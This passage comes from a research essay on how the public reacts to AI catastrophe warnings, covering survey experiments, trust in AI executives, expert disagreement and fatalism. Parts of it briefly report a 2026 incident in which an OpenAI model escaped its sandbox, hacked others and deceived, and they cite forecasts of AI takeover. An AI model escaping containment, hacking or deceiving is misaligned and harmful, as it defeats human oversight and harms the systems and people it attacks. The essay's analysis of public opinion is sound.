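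The audience was also unusual. These people chose to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. It is unclear which way this biases the result. People who come to such a talk may be unusually open to the argument, but many had already accepted it, which left less room for the talk to change their estimates. The 6-point average across these 89 people therefore can't be used to estimate how the talk would affect the public.

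Asking people how their own views changed is an even weaker design, but it can produce more impressive numbers. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence and then reported how it had changed their views. Afterward, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The article probably didn't move more people than an hour at Harvard did. People who have to describe how an article affected them likely feel that they ought to report some effect.

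### Warnings from named company leaders

None of these studies tested the effect of naming an AI insider. The closest they came to an insider warning was a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Kestin and Soares asked their audience whether they agreed with it, but did not present it as information about what company leaders believe.

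Outside experiments, company leaders have been warning the public for years. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pairs bleak statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir with an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Voters have many other reasons to dislike AI, so the poll can't show how much the warnings affected their views.

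The most relevant test so far used focus groups. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The July script told listeners to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

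For the August groups, Engagious removed the three executives and instead described a real incident, which became known by the name of the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (its "sandbox"), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People who might have dismissed a catastrophe as science fiction now found it plausible.

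This suggests that an event persuades people better than an executive's opinion, but the comparison is between two small groups, and Engagious did not assign people to them at random. The script also changed in other ways, any of which could have helped. The August version acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanising.

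The result does fit Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people need something familiar to compare a danger with. They use the same theory to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was also about the end of civilisation. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Until recently, AI insiders who warned of losing control of a model had nothing similarly familiar to compare it with.

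### Worry, policy support and action

The studies measured such different things that a rise in one can easily pass for a rise in another.

| Study | View of catastrophic risk | Support for priority or policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose by about a quarter of a point out of five | Measured, but not reported in the article's main text | Same for a petition |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | People's choice of the most compelling message; extinction came last |
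| Kestin and Soares | Average estimate up 6 points | Agreement that it should be a priority up from 93% to 96% | Not measured |
| Wilson | 52% said they had become more concerned | 56% said they had become more supportive | No result reported |
| Engagious | Executives' warnings convinced liberals only; a real incident did better | High whether or not people feared catastrophe | No result reported |

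Extinction headlines can raise concern about extinction and still be the message people would least like to receive, so the second row is consistent with the first.

The gap in Hoes and Gilardi's row is frustrating because their second experiment measured support for AI governance and could have shown whether concern turned into policy support. Other researchers can check the public data, but they are unlikely to get a clear answer. If worry affects support no more than it seemed to in the American climate replication, a rise in worry of 0.2 standard deviations would increase support by only 0.04 standard deviations, or about 2 percentage points if opinion were evenly split. With 3,000 people in four equal groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.14 standard deviations, or about 7 points.

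Engagious found that its July participants backed all six policies it described, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. People have other reasons to want such rules, including concern for their children, their privacy and their jobs. If the wider public is similar, frightening people about extinction isn't needed to win majorities in a poll, and can't add many supporters to policies that most people already favour.

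A warning could still make existing supporters care more, and the Harvard audience provides weak evidence of this. The share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose by only 3 points, since nearly everyone already agreed, but the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

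## Whether people believe AI insiders, and what expert disagreement does

Extinction headlines make people rate AI as somewhat more dangerous even when no particular person gives the warning. If the headline names an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI, readers also have to decide whether to trust that employee. They may think the employee must know what AI can do from helping to build it, or will say whatever raises the price of what their company sells, and many probably think both.

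Polls suggest that most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, which should make those leaders' warnings less persuasive. But this distrust doesn't necessarily weaken support for regulation, because people who distrust a company have a good reason to want the government to watch it. Disagreement among experts may be a bigger obstacle than distrust, and AI experts disagree about both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

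### An admission or an advertisement

Listeners usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. An AI researcher who says that their company's product could kill people may put off customers and encourage politicians to restrict the company. The researcher has probably also tested models that nobody outside the company has seen. Listeners who reason this way should take the warning very seriously.

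On the other reading, the warning is good for business. To say that AI might overpower humanity is also to say that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors are paying for. Strict rules may also hurt small rivals more than a large company with many lawyers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" seeking protection from start-ups and open-source competitors. (Andreessen invests in AI himself, so the same suspicion applies to him.)

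A reputation for caution can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He thinks a reputation for responsibility sometimes attracts customers too. If so, a warning that seems to hurt Anthropic's business may bring in enough engineers to make up for the harm. The warning may still be sincere, but outsiders can't infer much about Anthropic's sincerity from how much its warnings seem to hurt its business.

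### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the choice of reading matters so much. In terms of odds, it is

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how likely the insider was to give the warning if it was true with how likely they were to give it if it was false.

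In an example with invented numbers, three listeners each think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI is seriously dangerous. All assume that an insider would speak up half the time if the danger were real. The first thinks that insiders have every reason to keep quiet and would warn the public only 5% of the time if AI were safe. The second thinks that warnings are advertising and that insiders would issue them 40% of the time if AI were safe. The third gives each theory a 50% chance of being right.

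| Listener's theory | Warning if there is danger | Warning if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Undecided | 50% | 22.5% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Advertisement | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |

The first listener goes from 10% to 53% after hearing the same sentence, while the second barely changes. The undecided listener ends up much closer to the cynic than to the believer.

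That listener also has reason to trust the insider less, because advertisers issue warnings far more often than reluctant witnesses do. With these numbers, the listener's estimate of the chance that the insider is advertising rises from 50% to 81%. A survey experiment could therefore find that an insider's warning doubled people's belief in the danger and also made them trust the insider less, and both reactions would be reasonable.

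### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

Few people do this arithmetic, but classic experiments suggest they reason in a similar way. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read the views of either a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

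Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, varied what people knew about a politician who favoured protecting the environment over business. He changed more minds and seemed less biased when his background or his audience gave him a reason to say the opposite. Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, similarly found that Americans were more likely to reject the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" if a Republican politician debunked it.

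In all of these experiments, the speaker's interest was obvious: a criminal who calls for harsher courts is clearly arguing against his own. People disagree about where an AI executive's interest lies. The experiments therefore show that listeners respond favourably to statements made against the speaker's interest, but not that they would recognise such a statement from Sam Altman.

The closest evidence on AI executives still comes from the Engagious focus groups, where executives' warnings persuaded liberals more than conservatives. Participants were also sceptical of optimistic claims, and disbelieved much of a script about AI's benefits for health, food production and the economy.

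No randomised experiment appears to have tested technology companies' endorsements of regulation, but Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 1,690 adults about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry. It found that 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought they were designed equally for both. The other 33% didn't know enough to say. Most people who have an opinion therefore hold something like Andreessen's view.

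Yet in the same survey, 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety-test results and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. People may be suspicious of a rule because AI companies support it, but their suspicion of the companies hasn't turned them against regulation. Only a survey experiment could show whether the companies' endorsement reduces support for a proposal.

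Insiders also tend to mix warnings with promises, and the promises may reduce support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment, and the positive ones lowered support for regulation. Environmental benefits are very different from medical ones, but an essay that opens with the diseases AI could cure and then asks for rules may likewise lose some of the support it seeks.

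### Trust in AI company leaders

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

People trust independent scientists more than AI company chief executives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% had a lot or some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, while 13% had a lot of trust in the chief executives and 34% had none. The 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day were more trusting of these executives, and more of them trusted the executives (44%) than Congress (34%).

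Amodei has probably warned the public in more detail than any other chief executive, but this doesn't seem to have won him much trust among young Americans. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose view of AI's future is more optimistic. Many respondents may barely know who Amodei is and distrust technology executives by default. If they do know him, the result is some evidence against the idea that warnings make a speaker credible.

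These questions all measure something slightly different from belief in a forecast. A person can think Amodei is irresponsible and still believe his warning about the danger. They might even find the warning more damning for that reason, as they would if a tobacco executive admitted that cigarettes cause cancer.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% distrusted AI company leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both distrusted the leaders and supported independent safety standards. These people may not need to believe an insider's forecast to be concerned about AI or to support safety standards.

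People who reject a warning also haven't usually cited distrust. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned more important problems, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. Suspicion of the signatories was not a recurring theme. However, the sentence participants judged doesn't mention the company leaders who signed it, so they had little reason to think about anyone's motives. A message that names Altman might well prompt that suspicion.

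### Executives, employees and people who have resigned

These polls asked about leaders and chief executives, and there is no comparable figure for the researchers who work, or used to work, under them.

The theory that AI warnings are advertising fits executives best. Employees' warnings look more like admissions, but how much an employee risks depends on the employer. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, so Anthropic researchers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive.

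Meta's signatories, who include its chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, are a better example of people speaking against their apparent interest. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. By the logic of the classic experiments, Zhao's signature should persuade people more than Amodei's if they know what Zuckerberg thinks, though most people presumably don't.

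People who resign give up a salary, and often the prospect of much more money, so few would do it as a marketing exercise. But they can have other interests, since some go on to run organisations whose work matters more if AI is dangerous. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's group, for example, now campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040.

A single resignation is also weak evidence, even if it is sincere, because a large workforce can include a few people who would become terrified of AI whether or not it was dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams together employ about 26,000 people. If one in a thousand were like this, that would be 26 people, enough for a resignation letter every two weeks for a year. The public would learn more from the share of staff who are frightened than from the most frightened among them.

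### The November 2026 delay as a costly signal

A company can try to prove its sincerity through what economists call a *costly signal*, a sacrifice too large for an insincere company to copy. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. ABC News reported the delay to a general audience in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

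StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the delay was a significant sacrifice. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. He also says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft.

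Lifland (2026), an outside forecaster, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that his group's model estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research.

The figure of two or three days measures how much safer the delay makes the world, while a signal's credibility depends on what the sender gives up. Anthropic could prove its sincerity by destroying a billion dollars of its own money without making anyone safer. But a company that pauses in a race mainly loses ground to competitors, and it loses little if the delay hardly slows its progress. Anthropic could still lose some customers by launching a product later.

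*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced a delay, having dipped below their initial offering price the week before. One morning's trading is very noisy evidence, and the essay announcing the delay also proposed legislation that may have pleased shareholders. Still, if announcing a delay raises a company's value, a company that cared only about its value would announce one too.

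Anthropic seems to be giving up more in other parts of the package. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. It has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the same group and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 14-day wait would therefore probably slow Anthropic down more than the six-week delay did, even though it sounds smaller.

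It is still well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Critics had already doubted Anthropic's sincerity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says of an earlier proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

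Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have started the run in January anyway. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and they could in principle confirm such a delay.

Even a convincing signal would help only moderately. If the undecided listener in the example hears about the delay first and lowers the chance that Anthropic is merely advertising from 50% to 25%, the warning raises their belief in serious danger to 29%, compared with 20% if they hadn't heard about the delay. The announcement is too recent for anyone to have measured whether real listeners responded.

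### How much the experts disagree

Someone who decides that insiders are honest still has to decide whether they are right, and well-informed people give very different answers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts that people revised after METR, an outside evaluator, reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if no measures are taken to slow development. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed the previous spring, expected AGI decades later.

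| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | Median perhaps in early 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | AGI, if it happens by 2100 | 2047 |
| Median expert on the panel | AGI, if it happens by 2100 | 2050 |

The rows describe different events, so averaging them would not make sense. The gap is even stranger because superintelligence is normally considered harder to achieve than AGI, yet some people expect it twenty years before others expect AGI.

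The best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to change society gradually even if its capabilities advance rapidly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that before a more capable model can change society, developers have to turn it into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step limits how fast the change can happen. They note that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also say that one new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view.

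Their 2025 guide also says that the AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That claim is much harder to maintain after METR's report, but their argument about adoption doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem for them is their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, because the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an internal one that no customer had used yet.

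Researchers have proposed different explanations for why experts disagree so much. Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly about history and how technologies change societies, and less about technical facts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Its author suggests that a lack of knowledge makes people complacent, but it could equally be that people who already worry about AI read more about safety.

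If Fisher and Severini are even partly right, a layperson has better reason to believe insiders about what AI will be able to do than about what it will do to the economy. OpenAI's staff, for example, can see better than anyone whether their models are close to automating the company's research, but they have no special insight into how fast hospitals will replace nurses. Insiders' views on the risk of losing control of AI fall somewhere in between.

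### What dissent and uncertainty do to an audience

Experiments on other topics suggest that audiences react more negatively to expert disagreement than to uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, a survey experiment on about 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even a small minority of sceptical scientists noticeably reduced support for environmental regulation.

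This is a problem for insider warnings, since those who doubt them are not a small minority. But the true effect may be smaller, because studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Much larger experiments on the "97% of climate scientists" message found that learning about near-total agreement raised support for action by at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Learning about a little dissent is unlikely to lower support by many times as much, although people may give more weight to disagreement among experts than to agreement.

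Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to do little harm to people's trust in it. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, sometimes with a numerical range or a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both cases. The ranges hardly affected their trust in the figure or its source, while the verbal statements reduced trust a little.

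Those figures described the present. Forecasts of sea-level rise are closer to an AI timeline, and *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Howe et al., 2019) tested them on a national sample of Americans. Giving both a best and a worst case increased trust in scientists and acceptance of the message, while giving only a worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

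An AI forecaster who gives a range of dates may therefore lose no trust, and could even gain some. Insiders' warnings about extinction are less likely to gain trust. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" has no upper limit, and any honest forecaster would have to add that nobody knows how to measure such a probability. That kind of admission removed the benefit of giving a range in Howe and colleagues' experiment. These inferences are by analogy, because a probability for a one-off event differs from a range around a quantity that scientists can measure.

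Logically, expert disagreement should matter less when deciding whether to guard against a possible catastrophe than when deciding whether a fact is true. If half of the experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other half at nearly zero, someone who trusts both halves equally should put it at about 5%, which is easily enough to justify a safety test. Nate Soares makes this point in remarks quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, saying that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Ordinary people may not think about AI this way. They may take expert disagreement as a reason to wait, which is how opponents of environmental regulation have used it.

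### Whether insiders have a consensus to report

"Most AI insiders expect X" sounds like a consensus message, but the available evidence can't support it.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the largest public statement of insiders' views, but its signatories are a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made shortly after publication, using employee numbers from LinkedIn.

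| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are only a lower limit on agreement. Some employees won't have seen the statement in time, and some work in sales or catering and have no particular view. Others may have been afraid to sign. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. For most staff at these companies to agree with the statement, about 48% of those who didn't sign would also have to agree with it. That is possible, and senior researchers seem to have signed at a higher rate than everyone else, but a list of volunteers can't show whether most staff agree.

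The signatories didn't agree on a forecast either. The statement mentions a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond human understanding or control, and says that companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research. It gives no date and no probability of catastrophe. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which supports the statement, describes its wording as deliberately ambiguous, so that people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares complains that "emerging risks" could mean either security problems that companies already face or the end of humanity. The vague wording helped to collect more than a thousand signatures, but it also means that they can't be cited as support for a claim such as "insiders expect superintelligence by 2028".

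A proper random survey would fix the first problem and could fix the second, but a subtler one would remain, because people's views of AI affect whether they become insiders. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to take a job building it, people who find it unacceptably dangerous are more likely to refuse or resign, and those who consider it overrated mostly work elsewhere. Even a perfect survey of insiders would therefore overrepresent some views among people qualified to judge, though it would still give the public accurate and useful information about what insiders believe.

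Campaigners can instead report the raw number, saying that 1,386 employees have signed. People do respond to counts without a denominator. The petition that cancelled most of the 97% message's effect listed thousands of signatures from people who rejected the scientific consensus. Climate researchers treat it as a standard example of misinformation because so many signatures make a small minority look like a divided profession. The AI statement has far better-qualified signatories and makes a more modest claim, but its signature count is no better as evidence of what the rest of the profession thinks.

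## Whether alarming forecasts make people fatalistic

Someone can trust an AI insider and believe the forecast but still see no point in regulation. If they think AI will overpower humanity in two years whatever anyone does, safety tests will seem pointless to them. Climate researchers have argued for years about whether gloomy messages produce this attitude, and campaigners for AI regulation have reason to worry about it too.

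In experiments on health and climate, frightening messages have seldom reduced support for action on average. They may be more likely to reduce people's efforts than to change what people say they want. Most Americans expect very powerful AI and also want strict rules for it, so expecting such AI doesn't by itself make people give up. Much less is known about whether they think the rules would work.

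### Three kinds of fatalism

People use "fatalism" for at least three beliefs about AI, which have different consequences for regulation.

People who think powerful AI will come whatever anyone does have little reason to support a ban, but that belief may make them want safety rules more. California, for example, has strict building codes because earthquakes can't be prevented.

Most of the insiders quoted so far have not predicted that powerful AI will end badly whatever anyone does. On that bleaker view, rules could only buy time. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with survival being by far the more likely outcome, so a reader who concludes that humanity is doomed has gone well beyond his forecast.

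Others think their own voice doesn't count. They may believe a safety law would work but expect politicians to ignore them. They can still tell a pollster that they favour the law, but they have less reason to write to a politician or change their vote, so polls on policy support are a poor way to detect this belief.

### How people respond to a threat

The best-known theory of when fear fails to persuade is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Researchers have mostly used it to study health warnings, such as the stories about heavy drinking in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*.

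In the model, people who hear about a threat first judge how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). If they think the answer to both is yes, they try to reduce the danger (*danger control*). Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear (*fear control*) and may avoid the subject, deny the threat or turn against whoever raised it.

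A bare statement that AI could kill everyone this decade describes an extreme threat and offers no response, so under the model it should produce fear control. Frightened readers may be more likely to call extinction science fiction than to say they have given up. In a survey, they would look like people whom the warning never frightened, and researchers who asked only about hopelessness would miss them.

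### What happens when a warning offers no remedy

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction.

The researchers also compared messages that assured people they could act effectively with messages that gave no such assurance. The messages without assurance had a positive effect, although they should have had a negative one if fear without a remedy backfires.

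| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |

Fear appeals seem to be roughly twice as effective when they also tell people what they can do, but they still work without that advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues go further and conclude that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

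That conclusion is about averages for broad types of message, and the individual results varied enormously. The published confidence interval for the overall average implies that the 248 results had a standard deviation of about 0.52. With around 110 people in a typical sample, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.19. The variation in the true effects is then roughly

√(0.52² − 0.19²) ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

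If the true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.29, about a quarter of them are below zero. So frightening messages probably backfire sometimes, though nobody has found a type that reliably backfires.

It is also uncertain whether the efficacy statements caused the difference in the table, because messages that include them may differ in other ways. Experiments that varied efficacy directly are better evidence, but their results are mixed. In one by Wong and Cappella, with more than 270 people in each comparison, a frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the message with no efficacy statement did best. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found some negative effects, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long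 dispute among researchers.

Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24), so warning that AI could kill everyone may work no better than warning that it could do terrible harm. Frightening messages also had a smaller average effect in samples of the general public (0.14) than among university students (0.34), although this difference could be due to chance.

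Most of these experiments concerned health, where people can usually follow the advice on their own, as the Czechs who got vaccinated did. Fear may therefore be less useful in politics than these averages suggest. Climate change is the closer comparison to AI regulation.

### Climate fatalism

In surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to address it, while those who considered it dangerous were more willing. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found that among 418 people in Britain, those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. Feeling helpless did not predict support.

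*Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis, found that hope about taking action correlated with engagement much more strongly (0.40) than hope about climate change in general (0.13). This fits the idea that people need to believe a response can work. But all of these findings are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. People who don't want to pay a carbon tax may decide it is already too late because that gives them an excuse, and campaigning may give people more reason to feel hopeful about it.

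In July 2025 David Suzuki, a famous and widely trusted Canadian environmentalist, said that the fight against climate change was lost. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* describes a survey of 1,431 Canadians taken within the next two months. About 18% remembered the headline, and the most common reactions among those who had discussed it were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Only 11–12% of Canadians believed that climate action no longer mattered. The survey can't show whether Suzuki raised that share, because nobody was randomly assigned to hear him, but he clearly didn't persuade most of the country to despair. Canadians guessed that 42% of their compatriots had given up, so fatalism may look much more common than it is.

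A large American experiment may soon give better evidence. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 10,000 adults that tested how people respond to learning what scientists project. The researchers were particularly interested in "doomers", who expect worse climate impacts and a large fall in world population or income per person by 2100. They thought doomers might either support extreme policies or disengage entirely. By February 2026 they had presented only preliminary results.

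### Bleak climate forecasts and gloomy messages

If bleak forecasts make people fatalistic, support for policies should fall as the forecasts get worse. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia tested this in Spain in *The limits of alarm* (2026). In April 2024, they randomly assigned 3,019 people to see one of six climate projections for 2100, ranging from 1.5°C of warming with 15% more extreme weather to 4°C with 200% more. Participants then rated their support for government spending on measures such as renewable energy plants, and for higher taxes to pay for it.

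Support was about the same whichever projection people saw. A second experiment with 3,997 people, which varied the type of disaster instead, also found no consistent effect. Only about 330 people rated each policy after each projection, so the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Its results therefore make a large increase in alarm or despair unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. The projections also concerned 2100, which most participants won't live to see.

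One American experiment with 1,760 participants did find a drop in support. Independents who read a bleak passage about climate change before a description of the country's 2022 climate law supported the law less. The passage didn't say that it was too late to act, and a drop in one political group is weak evidence.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran the largest test of gloomy messages, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention, a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Members of the team write in *Scientific American* that the message had no effect on policy support or climate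 beliefs.

The same message reduced people's effort on a tree-planting task. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers had a real tree planted for each page they completed, up to eight. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

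They also suggest that participants were simply running out of time. The interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest, and the tree-planting task came last in the survey. An appeal to work together and a letter to a future generation also reduced tree planting, though neither seems likely to make people despair, and the letter raised policy support more than any other intervention. Helplessness may have played some part, but the results can be explained without it.

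The gloomy message also appeared to lower policy support among people who had doubted climate change or only moderately believed in it. The researchers estimated those earlier beliefs with a statistical model rather than measuring them, so the finding is tentative. These people were more likely reacting against the message than becoming fatalistic, because people who doubt that climate change is happening can hardly think it is too late to stop it.

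Explaining a remedy seems to build more support for it than describing the danger does. Stantcheva and colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos on how climate policies work increased support for those policies, while videos that only described the impacts of climate change did not. According to Bilén and colleagues, about 60% of that survey's respondents in high-income countries thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction if nobody did anything to limit it. Most of these respondents therefore already accepted an extremely bleak forecast, but one that depended on inaction.

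### Deadlines

A short AI timeline resembles a climate deadline more than a projection for 2100. In 2018, many news organisations said a United Nations climate report gave the world 12 years to act. Critics, including some scientists who helped write it, objected that the deadline would cause despair.

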